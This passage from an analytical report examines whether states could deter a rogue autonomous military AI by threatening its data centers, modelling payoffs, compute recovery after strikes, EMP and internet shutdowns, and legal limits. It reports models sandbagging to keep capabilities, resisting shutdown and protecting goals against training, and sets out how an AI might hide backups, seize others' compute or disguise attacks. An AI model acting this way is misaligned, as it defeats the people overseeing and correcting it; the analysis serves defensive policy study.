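The AI might hold back if waiting offered a better chance. Suppose it expects q to be back at 0.6 next year, when an attack would be worth 30. Attacking now is worth 2.5, plus the value of a second attempt if the first fails and the infrastructure survives, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.5, for a total of about 17. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, so the AI waits, and the states have a year to strengthen their defenses again.

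The third AI seeks unlimited growth, so it has a lot to lose. Suppose it values its peaceful growth at 500 and expects its compute to multiply by 2.5 each year, as AI chip sales have. A strike that set it back a year would leave it, at every later date, with 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. If value rises in step with compute, L is 300 and the left side is 120, so the port isn't worth the risk.

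The same AI may also have opportunities to gain much more. If it could seize Taiwan's chip factories for a gain of 300, with the same 0.6 chance of success, the expected gain would be 180 and the threat would fail. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers the extreme case of an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. To keep it peaceful, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Tarsney finds that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected value, unless their peaceful prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking power. In a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power, he thinks we can infer much less about what an AI will do from the fact that power is generally useful.

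The last AI has a hidden backup that would preserve 90 percent of infrastructure worth 100. This reduces L to 10 and the left side to 4, so the AI attacks. The states don't know about the backup, so they still put L at 100 and expect their threat to deter the AI.

The AI may not fully trust its backup, since testing the backup could reveal it. If p is the chance that the backup stays hidden and works when the AI needs it, L is 100 − 90p. The threat deters the AI as long as p is below about 0.28. States could therefore strengthen their threat by letting the AI see them search for backups, even if they never found one.

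| The AI's situation | L | 0.4 × L | q × G | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a territory for 30 years, with a rival nearby | 160 | 64 | 30 | Yes |
| Holding a territory for 30 years, with no rival | 20 | 8 | 30 | No |
| Finishing a single operation | 0 | 0 | 30 | No |
| Seeking growth, considering the port | 300 | 120 | 30 | Yes |
| Seeking growth, considering the chip factories | 300 | 120 | 180 | No |
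| Relying on a hidden backup | 10 | 4 | 30 | No |

### What do present models try to preserve?

*Beyond Control*, an essay on AI rights, mentions recent tests in which AI models appeared to protect themselves by resisting shutdown. A model can do this without valuing survival for its own sake because, as with the chess robot, shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

AI models sometimes seem to act to protect their abilities. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing capabilities useful for a long-term goal. The goals in the model's instructions significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved, so it is risky to generalize from one test to a military system, whose instructions might produce quite different behavior.

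Other behavior concerns what later models will be like. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report that they noticed GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training in transcripts of routine tests. The model sometimes considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this, and the tests did not mention training. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards during training. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting, but the researchers warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, models sometimes describe these later versions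 as their own future selves.

This is some evidence that a model can act to preserve goals, but hardly evidence that it would act to preserve a data center. The weights of GLM-5.3, for example, are publicly available on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, on the hosting site Hugging Face, so destroying any one data center would not erase the model. An AI that cared only about passing on its goals might regard a particular data center as replaceable if another could run its successor.

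The threat of capture might deter such an AI more than the threat of destruction. Omohundro calls a system's goals its most precious part, because someone who changed them maliciously could turn the system against its original goals. If states seized a copy of a military AI's weights and retrained it, they could use the copy against the original. A missile strike would destroy the AI's hardware but would not give them that advantage.

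The evidence also raises doubt that a threat would influence an AI that understood it. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action would cause and acting on that knowledge. The post cites signs from recent incidents that models can have the knowledge and fail to use it, particularly after long efforts to get past an obstacle. An AI in that condition might accurately describe the missiles aimed at its data centers and still attack the port.

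None of these models commanded drones or had a data center to lose. A military AI might be trained differently and would face an enemy instead of a tester. The tests make it less plausible that an AI would ignore its own future altogether, but we can't use them to estimate L.

### Threats that leave the AI something to keep

Threatening to destroy everything gives the largest possible L, but it leaves nothing more to threaten if the AI acts anyway. Suppose the states threaten all of its infrastructure, worth 100, to protect the port. The left side is 40 and the threat should hold, but the AI misjudges the risk and takes the port. It now expects the same attack whether it stops there or advances on the capital. For that second decision c equals r, so the threat gives the AI no reason to hold back.

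*Risk-Averse AIs* describes a similar problem in peacetime. An AI with goals its developers don't want may expect them to modify it or shut it down as soon as it acts on those goals, so it would have little to lose by rebelling, even if the rebellion might fail.

A graduated threat attaches a smaller loss to the smaller offense. The states could threaten a training site worth 40 if the port falls, and the remaining 60 if the AI advances on the capital. At the old probabilities the smaller threat would be too weak, since 0.4 × 40 is 16. But the threat of a limited strike is easier to believe, because the states would usually lose less by carrying it out. If that raises c from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side becomes 0.8 × 40 = 32, just enough to protect the port.

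If the port falls anyway and the states destroy the training site, the AI still has assets worth 60 to protect. Suppose it has a 0.4 chance of taking the capital and gaining another 50, so the advance is worth 20. With c at 0.5 and r at 0.1 again, the remaining threat is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 60 = 24, so the AI does better to stop. The states would reserve the threat of total destruction for the act they most wanted to prevent.

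Graduated threats take time because the states have to see whether the AI has stopped, and the AI has to see that they have stopped too. Lonergan warns that speed can undermine reassurance if nobody can halt a punishment once it begins. Automatic retaliation might convince an AI that a strike was certain, but it could also continue through every stage of the plan after the AI had given in.

Omohundro thinks a defeated military AI would agree to changes in its goals that preserved some of the original ones, because the alternative is complete destruction. If so, it might also accept terms such as giving up a port to keep its remaining data centers.

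The states can also offer something for restraint. If refraining brings the AI a benefit B, such as a dependable electricity supply, the condition becomes:

(c − r) × L + B > q × G

For the AI with the hidden backup, the threat offset only 4 of the expected gain of 30, so the states would have to offer a benefit of more than 26 to keep the peace. An offer can therefore work where a threat alone cannot, if the AI wants what the states can give.

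How large the offer needs to be depends heavily on the AI's attitude to risk. Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, argues that many different goals would make an AI risk-averse about resources. In a talk on their joint work, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon imagines an AI that has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance of getting caught and shut down, but could instead cooperate for a reward. On Shulman's argument, a risk-averse AI would choose the reward if the offer was credible, unless it was very likely to win.

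*Risk-Averse AIs* puts numbers on this. It considers an AI that values a wealth of w dollars at:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

If an AI values having x dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01x), that value can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. A rebellion with a 50 percent chance of winning the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5, if failure leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI sees a 51 percent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Even if such an AI owned very little, losing it would be a large loss.

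The figures describe preferences that the paper suggests developers could train into AIs, and a military AI might not have them. A more risk-averse AI is also not always safer. The paper notes that an AI with extreme risk aversion would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a larger but less certain payment. Similarly, a military AI might avoid a major war but still seize undefended islands.

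Any such bargain depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that under current law, people and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, although both would suffer in the fight. In a commentary for LawAI, they add that basic rights protecting an AI from harm would not solve this. People could not credibly promise to respect those rights as AIs became more capable, and even a credible promise would remove the incentive to fight only in some versions of the dilemma. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property instead. For infrastructure, this might mean a long-term electricity contract worth more to both sides than a war.

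The AI would also have to be believable. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its agreements a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. Thorstad's review of the evidence on hidden goals shows that such verification is far off, since even current systems are hard to interpret and an AI with bad goals would have a reason to hide them.

What the states offer also matters, because *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that large payments could put an AI in a position to seize more. New chips would appeal most to an AI that sought growth, but it could keep them and use them to build its reserves. Electricity is safer to offer, since an AI can store little of it relative to what a large data center uses, and the states can cut it off the day the agreement breaks down.

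## How much destruction would stop the AI, and for how long?

A strike on an AI's compute could make its military plan fail by leaving it too little compute to run, slowing its work, or delaying its recovery until the opportunity has passed. These outcomes require very different amounts of destruction. An AI that lost nine-tenths of its chips could almost certainly still run, but it would work more slowly and might need nine months to several years to regain the lost compute.

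### Minimum, speed and recovery

An AI could keep running on very little hardware. Two older servers with 16 chips between them can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so if an AI had a million such chips, states would have to destroy more than 99.998 percent of them to stop it from running even one copy. They would also struggle to confirm that they had succeeded, because ordinary training already leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and in saved files. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

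A military operation usually needs far more than one copy of the AI. If taking a port requires 5 percent of the AI's compute, the AI can still take it after a strike destroys 90 percent, because the remaining 10 percent is twice what it needs. But a war against several well-defended countries might require 40 percent, and the same strike would stop that war until the AI found more machines.

If the AI still has enough chips to run after a strike, losing the others slows it down. A calculation that keeps all of its chips busy for six hours would take 60 hours on a tenth of them. In combat, this delay can leave the AI working from an outdated plan. Suppose it revises its plan every 10 minutes and a strike stretches that to 100 minutes. A ship moving at 15 knots covers 25 nautical miles in that time, so the AI would keep sending drones to places that ships had left.

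On many tasks, output falls by a smaller share than compute does, because the last chips added help less than the first ones. If output rises with the square root of compute, destroying half the chips reduces the AI's output by 29 percent. Destroying 90 percent reduces it by 68 percent, and destroying 99 percent reduces it by 90 percent. The AI can also drop less urgent work, so a moderate strike might barely slow the work that the states want to stop.

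### How fast would the compute come back?

Suppose the AI's compute would double every 10 months if nobody attacked it. This is close to the historical global rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates that installed Nvidia compute doubled every 9.8 months between 2019 and late 2024. If the stock on the day of the strike is 1, the planned stock t months later is 2^(t/10). The strike destroys 90 percent of the stock, leaving 0.1.

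If outside fabs keep delivering on schedule, the AI still receives every chip it was going to get, which adds 2^(t/10) − 1. It is back at its old level when:

0.1 + 2^(t/10) − 1 = 1

This gives 2^(t/10) = 1.9, so t = 10 × log2(1.9), or about 9 months.

Growth might instead depend on the surviving stock, for example because the AI pays for new chips with money that its existing chips earn. The remaining tenth then has to double until it reaches the old level:

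0.1 × 2^(t/10) = 1

Now t = 10 × log2(10), or about 33 months.

With outside deliveries, destroying 99 percent instead of 90 adds less than three weeks to the delay. Even total destruction would set the AI back only 10 months, provided it had a copy of its weights and somewhere to install the new chips. If growth depends on the surviving stock, going from 90 to 99 percent adds 33 months.

The AI doesn't have to recover fully before it attacks, because it can start once it has enough compute for the operation. After a 90 percent strike, the wait would be:

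| Share of its old compute the operation needs | Wait if outside fabs deliver on schedule | Wait if growth depends on the surviving stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | None | None |
| 20 percent | 1.4 months | 10 months |
| 40 percent | 3.8 months | 20 months |
| 80 percent | 7.7 months | 30 months |
| 100 percent | 9.3 months | 33 months |

These times also depend on how fast the chip industry grows. Epoch AI reports that yearly growth in new computing capacity fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, with some sign of a further slowdown that is not statistically significant. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, projects that by 2031 the world's AI compute will grow only 1.25-fold a year, mainly because lithography machines will be scarce. At that rate, compute would double about every 37 months, and recovery from the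 same strike would take almost three years with outside deliveries and more than ten without them. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, so more efficient chips would shorten these times somewhat.

Counting chips by raw computing speed may overstate the delay for an AI that mainly needs to run itself. How well chips run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the AI's own capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would double every five and a half months, and the two recovery times would fall to about 5 and 18 months.

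Destroying the fabs as well would stop the production of new chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a fab typically takes three to five years to build. Packaging, shipping and installation would add about seven months, so the first replacement chips might enter service three and a half to five and a half years after the strike. The AI could still use any chips already in warehouses or in other people's data centers.

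### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A simulation published in 2026 also accounts for improving algorithms. To test whether rival governments could deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, it measures how long strikes would delay the United States or China in building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The simulation starts with the "effective compute" needed to reach that level, which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a given model, the same chips count double. The simulation takes its baseline for the growth of the world's compute from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It estimates each country's share and the sizes of its sites partly from Epoch AI's data, and gives China about 14 percent of the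 total, falling to 9 percent by the time of the strike. A further model links compute to better algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. The simulation then removes compute and compares the new timeline with the old one.

Strikes on only the largest data centers achieve little, even when they destroy 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute. If chip factories keep delivering on schedule, the number of missing chips stays the same while the planned total grows, so the loss becomes a smaller share of that total. A country that loses 90 percent of its compute is 8.6 months behind its original schedule after 10 months, 3.7 months behind after 20, and 1.7 months behind after 30.

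Destroying the leading chip and packaging plants delays the country far longer, at best almost ten times as long. There are fewer than a dozen such plants, and by one estimate, losing them would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. But this works best early, because by the time an AI project looks threatening enough to justify bombing the plants, most of the chips it needs may already be running.

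Hitting the data centers and the fabs together doesn't raise the maximum delay much, but it makes a late attack more useful because the defender loses its existing chips and the fabs can no longer replace them. The most effective scenario starts with a strike that destroys 90 percent of existing compute, followed by strikes that destroy 90 percent of each month's new compute. If the loss of fabs has already cut production by 90 percent, only about 1 percent of the planned new compute survives.

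Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The author roughly estimates that such strikes generally cause a delay of one to five years, and concludes that they can delay a determined country but can't stop it permanently.

### What pooling does to a strike

Governments can offset much of the damage by moving the surviving compute to their most important project. In the simulation, the defender gives 90% of its remaining chips to the leading AI company, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined strike on data centers and fabs. After an attack on fabs alone, the company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

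Suppose the company had 10 percent of the country's compute before a strike and used 37 percent of that to serve customers, which is the simulation's starting value. Research then had 6.3 percent of the country's total. If the strike destroys 90 percent of all compute and the company receives nine-tenths of what is left, its research now has 9 percent of the old total, more than before the attack. Had the company started with 40 percent, its research would have dropped from about 25 percent to 9 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one AI company might own between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips, so both cases are plausible.

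Pooling compute works because the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI compute. The share left over may shrink, since Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

The simulation's conservative estimate is that an attacker would need to hit several dozen targets, counting data centers and fabs. That is probably too low for a strike meant to destroy 90 percent of a large country's compute. A single campus can contain several halls, which the attacker may have to hit separately. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If the remaining compute were in sites of similar size, there would be nearly 200 sites worldwide, and a state would have to find a site before it could strike it.

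The simulation also assumes that the government pays whatever it takes to keep building on the original schedule, which may understate the delays. The author acknowledges that private investors and insurers would hesitate to back a billion-dollar building that might be bombed, and that a government might not replace all of their money.

### When the defender is an AI

The simulation measures how long it takes to build a more capable AI, but an autonomous military AI would already exist. It might eventually try to build a successor, but it would only need to keep running to fight the next war. A strike that delayed the successor by three years could still leave the existing AI able to attack the next day.

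An AI might also gain less than a government from pooling compute. A government can move chips from video services and chatbots to the war effort, but an AI that already used all its compute for the war would have none left to move. An AI that also ran factories or sold services could redirect that compute to fighting.

The AI would then have to take compute from someone else. If it had a million H100-equivalents and lost 900,000, the loss would be less than 2 percent of the roughly 48 million that the world was on course to have by the end of 2026. If it could break into enough other data centers, it might recover in days instead of months, regardless of how many new chips the fabs were making. States could make this harder by isolating or switching off unused machines, which would cost them much less than bombing the data centers. They would have to prepare before the strike, since they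 might have only hours afterward.

If the states kept the AI out of other data centers and everyone refused to supply it, it would gain no new chips, so neither recovery formula would apply. If it had a tenth of its chips left and 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 8 percent of its original compute after two years.

Repeated strikes would be easier to sustain if no government were protecting the AI. The simulated attacker has to keep bombing a nuclear-armed rival for years, whereas states facing an uncontrolled AI might agree to prevent it from rebuilding. Whether they could sustain the strikes would depend on what weapons the AI has and whose territory it occupies.

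### Could better algorithms replace the lost chips?

An AI could also recover by doing more with the chips it had left. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If an AI kept a tenth of its chips and its algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, it would take about two years before it could again train a model as capable as before. If they improved sixtyfold a year, it would take less than seven months.

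After a strike, however, the AI would have fewer chips for experiments. How much that slows progress is very uncertain, and the answer changes the result completely:

| Yearly improvement before the strike | Progress continues at the old pace | Progress slows to a third | Progress slows to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 21 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 5.6 years |

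The table assumes that the number of chips stays at a tenth and that progress is steady after that. An AI that could do excellent research with little computing would be near the left of the table, while one that had relied on large experiments would be further to the right. The AI could also copy what others published, so destroying its chips wouldn't hold back its algorithms as long as AI research continued openly elsewhere.

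*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that threats against data centers will eventually stop working, because better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many places will let developers advance AI without big data centers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a plan based on a more hopeful view, that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. If so, halting chip production might delay such AI by decades, possibly without any limits on research.

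The disagreement is about how much computing a dangerous AI needs. If an autonomous military AI already exists, the chips needed to run it must exist too, and halting chip production would come too late to prevent it. A halt could still keep the AI from building a much stronger system. Better algorithms would let the AI do more with the same machines, so an amount of destruction that stopped an operation one year might not be enough the next.

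### Electromagnetic pulse and an internet shutdown

Bombs and missiles destroy one site at a time. Vermeer considered two ways to reach most of an AI's machines at once, an electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown, and found serious problems with both.

A nuclear explosion in space can produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires on the ground below and may damage the equipment connected to them. The standard estimate of the peak field is 50,000 volts per meter, which would induce about 500 volts in a conductor one centimeter long and could ruin small electronic parts. Longer wires collect more energy, so power lines and equipment on long cables are more vulnerable.

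Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which cuts the field to a tenth, or 5,000 volts per meter. Concrete and masonry provide less. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends at least 30 decibels for critical computers and data centers at one of its stricter levels of protection, which would reduce the field to about 1,600 volts per meter. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* says that many operators had overlooked the danger and taken no protective measures. The walls of an ordinary data center may still provide some protection, and surge protectors and the safeguards against static electricity in modern electronics also help. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

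The strong part of the field also covers a fairly small area. He estimates that exposing the whole contiguous United States to at least three-quarters of the peak field would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

He argues that this would be a sensible way to fight an AI only if four conditions were met. The pulse would have to damage enough equipment, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, and the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to resist the AI. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating, although the launch would look exactly like a nuclear first strike. He thinks it extremely unlikely that a global attack would meet all four.

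The third condition is particularly doubtful. A pulse would probably do more harm to the power grid than to shielded servers. An AI with generators, backups and shielded robots could lose much of its speed and still stay well above the minimum it needs to operate, while hospitals, water companies and armies lost their electricity. He suggests that if the states know which machines they want to stop, cutting the power to a data center cluster or a region would do less collateral damage than a pulse.

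Shutting down the internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, but it would leave the machines intact. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. All three would be difficult because the internet has many owners and alternative routes. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, satellites and private lines.

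The internet's domain name directory looks like the easiest of these targets, since nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are American. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after those servers went down. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly, since the names exist mainly for people's convenience.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies at each site would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. Containment could still support a strike by keeping the AI from taking over machines elsewhere while its own were down. A partial shutdown might be enough for that, but a narrow link can still carry orders, as with drones in the field.

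A less destructive way to slow or stop the AI would be to attack it with software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would spread to the AI's machines and waste their processing time, and another kind of AI that would hunt the rogue one and delete it. He considers such tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative. The hunting AI would need considerable independence to win, which could make it hard to control as well.

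He left out missile and bomb attacks because they lack global reach, a judgment he made after what he calls an "initial, cursory examination", and he suggests strikes on power generation as a subject for later work. States could slow one operation, or delay recovery from it, by hitting only the sites that the operation needed.

### When is a delay of months enough?

If the AI planned a war of a few weeks, a nine-month delay would last longer than the war. The states would then care much less about how fast the AI recovered than about whether the surviving tenth of its compute could carry out the plan. They would also have to strike before the AI sent out drones that no longer needed its data centers.

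If the AI can wait and try again, the delay has to change something. The port example shows how much. For the AI with backups, the extra loss from acting was 24 and the expected gain from the port was 30, so it attacked. Suppose a strike comes half the time and always interrupts the operation, but the AI can resume once it has recovered. During the delay, the states strengthen the port's defenses and lower the AI's chance of success from 0.6 by 5 percentage points a month. The expected gain is then:

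50 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × chance of success after the delay)

After a two-month delay, the chance is 0.5 and the expected gain is 27.5, so the AI still attacks. After five months, the chance is 0.35 and the gain is 23.75, just low enough to deter it. After nine months, the gain is 18.75. If the states could lower the chance by only 2 percentage points a month, they would need a year's delay to deter the AI, so a nine-month recovery would be too fast.

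The AI would use the same months to build drones, make copies of itself and look for hidden sites. If it strengthened its attack as quickly as the states strengthened their defenses, no delay would be long enough. States with working factories and open trade would have the advantage over an AI that had just lost most of its compute and couldn't buy more. If its growth depended on the compute that survived, it would need 33 months to return to its old level. By then the rest of the world, still doubling its compute every 10 months, would have ten times as much as on the day of the strike.

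Delaying an AI is most useful when its plan has a short deadline. The AI might want to attack before a new air defense system is ready, while an enemy's fleet is elsewhere, or before a rival AI catches up. A delay of a few months could ruin such a plan. An AI that wanted to control a region within 30 years could lose nine months several times and still succeed, so the states would have to be ready to strike again whenever it rebuilt.

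## What would carrying out the threat cost the states that made it?

People depend on the same data centers, power grids and cables that an autonomous military AI would use. A state that destroyed them would hurt its own population and armed forces, and if they were in another country, it might start a war with that country. The AI would consider these consequences when judging whether the states were bluffing, and it could make them worse by threatening power and water systems itself.

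### Sharing machines with an AI

On October 20, 2025, a fault at an Amazon site in northern Virginia disrupted banks, logistics companies and government offices. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) reports more than 6.5 million website outages. Nobody had damaged the building, and most services returned within a day. The effects of a missile strike would last much longer. Amazon was still replacing equipment in the Gulf six months after Iran's attacks.

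Fewer banks and hospitals keep their records in data centers built for AI, which might make those centers safer targets, but they are becoming harder to tell apart from ordinary data centers. According to the Modern War Institute article, operators are refitting many ordinary data centers with a mix of processors. An AI that needed only a few racks could run in a building that also serves a hospital, and a missile that destroyed its racks would probably destroy the hospital's as well.

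Carrying out the threat would also weaken the states' own armed forces. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argued in May 2026 that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's aircraft, missile defenses, space systems and drones (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, a US government that destroyed data centers at home might damage the network it needed to fight the AI.

Replacing the five largest AI campuses would cost about $130 billion at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion a gigawatt. Cutting their power would cost far less, but a sudden disconnection can disturb the grid for other users.

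### When a strike costs too much or too little

To see how the cost of a strike affects the threat, suppose in the port example that destroying the AI's data center after it has taken the port is worth 50 to the states, because it would hamper the next attack. Destroying it while the AI behaves is worth 10, because it would remove a future danger. The AI doesn't know what a strike would cost the states, but it considers every cost from zero up to some maximum equally likely. It expects them to strike if the cost is lower than the benefit.

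With a maximum cost of 100, the chance of a strike is 50/100 = 0.5 if the AI acts and 10/100 = 0.1 if it refrains. These are the starting values of c and r. With L at 100 and the expected gain at 30, other maximums give:

| Maximum cost of a strike | c | r | (c − r) × L | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 | No |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Yes |
| 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 | Yes |
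| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

If sharing the data center with hospitals and banks doubles the states' maximum cost of destroying it to 200, the AI thinks the states will probably hold back, and it takes the port. The threat is strongest when the maximum is 50. Below 50, the threat weakens again because the AI increasingly expects an attack whatever it does. At 10, the states would destroy the data center in any case, so the AI gains nothing by leaving the port alone.

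Some harm to the states from carrying out the threat therefore helps deterrence, because it gives them their own reason to leave a peaceful AI alone. That may reassure the AI more than a promise would. The values are invented, but the same problem would arise whenever states could gain from striking an AI that had done nothing yet.

### At home, in a third country, in a rival's territory

A government has the most options on its own territory. It can order a company to switch off the machines or a utility to cut the power, and engineers can restore service later. No foreign state has an obvious reason to retaliate. But the government's own voters and companies bear the losses, and it may have to impose them before the public has seen any sign of danger. The United States would face this choice more often than other countries because it has most of the world's AI compute.

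If the AI runs in rented data centers in a third country, the host government could shut them down itself or consent to a foreign strike. Without its consent, the UN Charter forbids using force on its territory except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. When the United States bombed the Islamic State in Syria in 2014, it argued that a state may defend itself on another's territory if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop an attacker. Many governments don't accept that argument. The host may also have a powerful ally, and the machines may belong to companies from yet another country, so a strike on a small state could lead to a dispute with a large one.

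A strike on a nuclear-armed rival is far more dangerous. A debate about this began on August 27, 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) generally means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He recommends diplomatic channels to China on AI, and a simulated crisis in which officials would work out under what conditions, and by what means, they might keep China from building AGI.

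Press coverage focused on the use of force, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) that Stokes acknowledged bombing data centers could lead to all-out war.

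In a reply reported in the same article, Hu Xijin, former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and against the American mainland. He said he wanted to prevent a war by convincing the other side that it would suffer heavily for an attack. Hu holds no government office, so this is not official policy, but an American planner could hardly assume that China would respond less forcefully.

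Stokes and Hu were discussing AI under Chinese control. If China's government had lost control of a military AI, it might want foreign help. It might also hide the loss out of embarrassment, or suspect that the Americans would destroy more than the AI's machines. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that a conventional attack on systems that also serve nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear war. Attacking a data center that handled military communications could pose that danger. An AI with military power might also control some of the weapons that would retaliate, in which case a strike wouldn't be safe even if the government consented to it.

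### What the law of armed conflict allows

The main rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the protocol, a building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data center that coordinates drones could qualify even if most of its customers were civilians.

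The attacker must then weigh the civilian harm it expects against the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. If two targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians less. States that could stop the drones by destroying a substation that feeds only the data center would struggle to justify attacking the whole city's grid.

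These rules favor denial over punishment. Destroying a data center while drones depend on it has an obvious military advantage. Destroying a training site because the port has fallen is harder to justify, since making an adversary regret its choice doesn't count as a military advantage. The states would have to show that the site helped the AI fight. The threat itself could also be illegal. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice stated that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be.

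Lawyers disagree about how to count lost data. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber warfare that began with an invitation from NATO's cyber defense center, contains no agreed position on whether data is an object the law protects, according to the newsletter thedreydossier. If data isn't such an object, erasing every medical record in a building might not count as damage in itself. Deaths that resulted from the missing records would still be civilian harm if the attacker could have expected them.

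It is also unclear how the law of armed conflict would classify a war against an AI, because that law binds states and organized armed groups. The people in and around the data center would keep their legal protection however the war was classified.

Individual commanders can face charges for breaking these rules. In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. Russia continued the strikes, so the law evidently restrains some governments less than others. An AI that knew this would take an unlawful threat more seriously if it came from one of the less restrained governments.

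### The AI's threats to power and water

An AI that had broken into the control systems of power grids and waterworks could threaten to shut them down if the states attacked its data centers. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise explored how American officials might cope with AI attacks on such systems. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts.

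The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through machines worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

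If the participants thought China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. But if they thought a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's help in locking down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. An AI could exploit this by making its attacks look like a government's, and the states might then threaten each other's data centers instead of the AI's.

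Shutting down the infected machines would also be difficult. Participants didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had no detailed list of infrastructure to disconnect and no good estimate of how much a shutdown would harm the economy. Companies would have to help, including foreign manufacturers of imported robots. Participants discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure how to carry them out. In one run, participants noted that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate.

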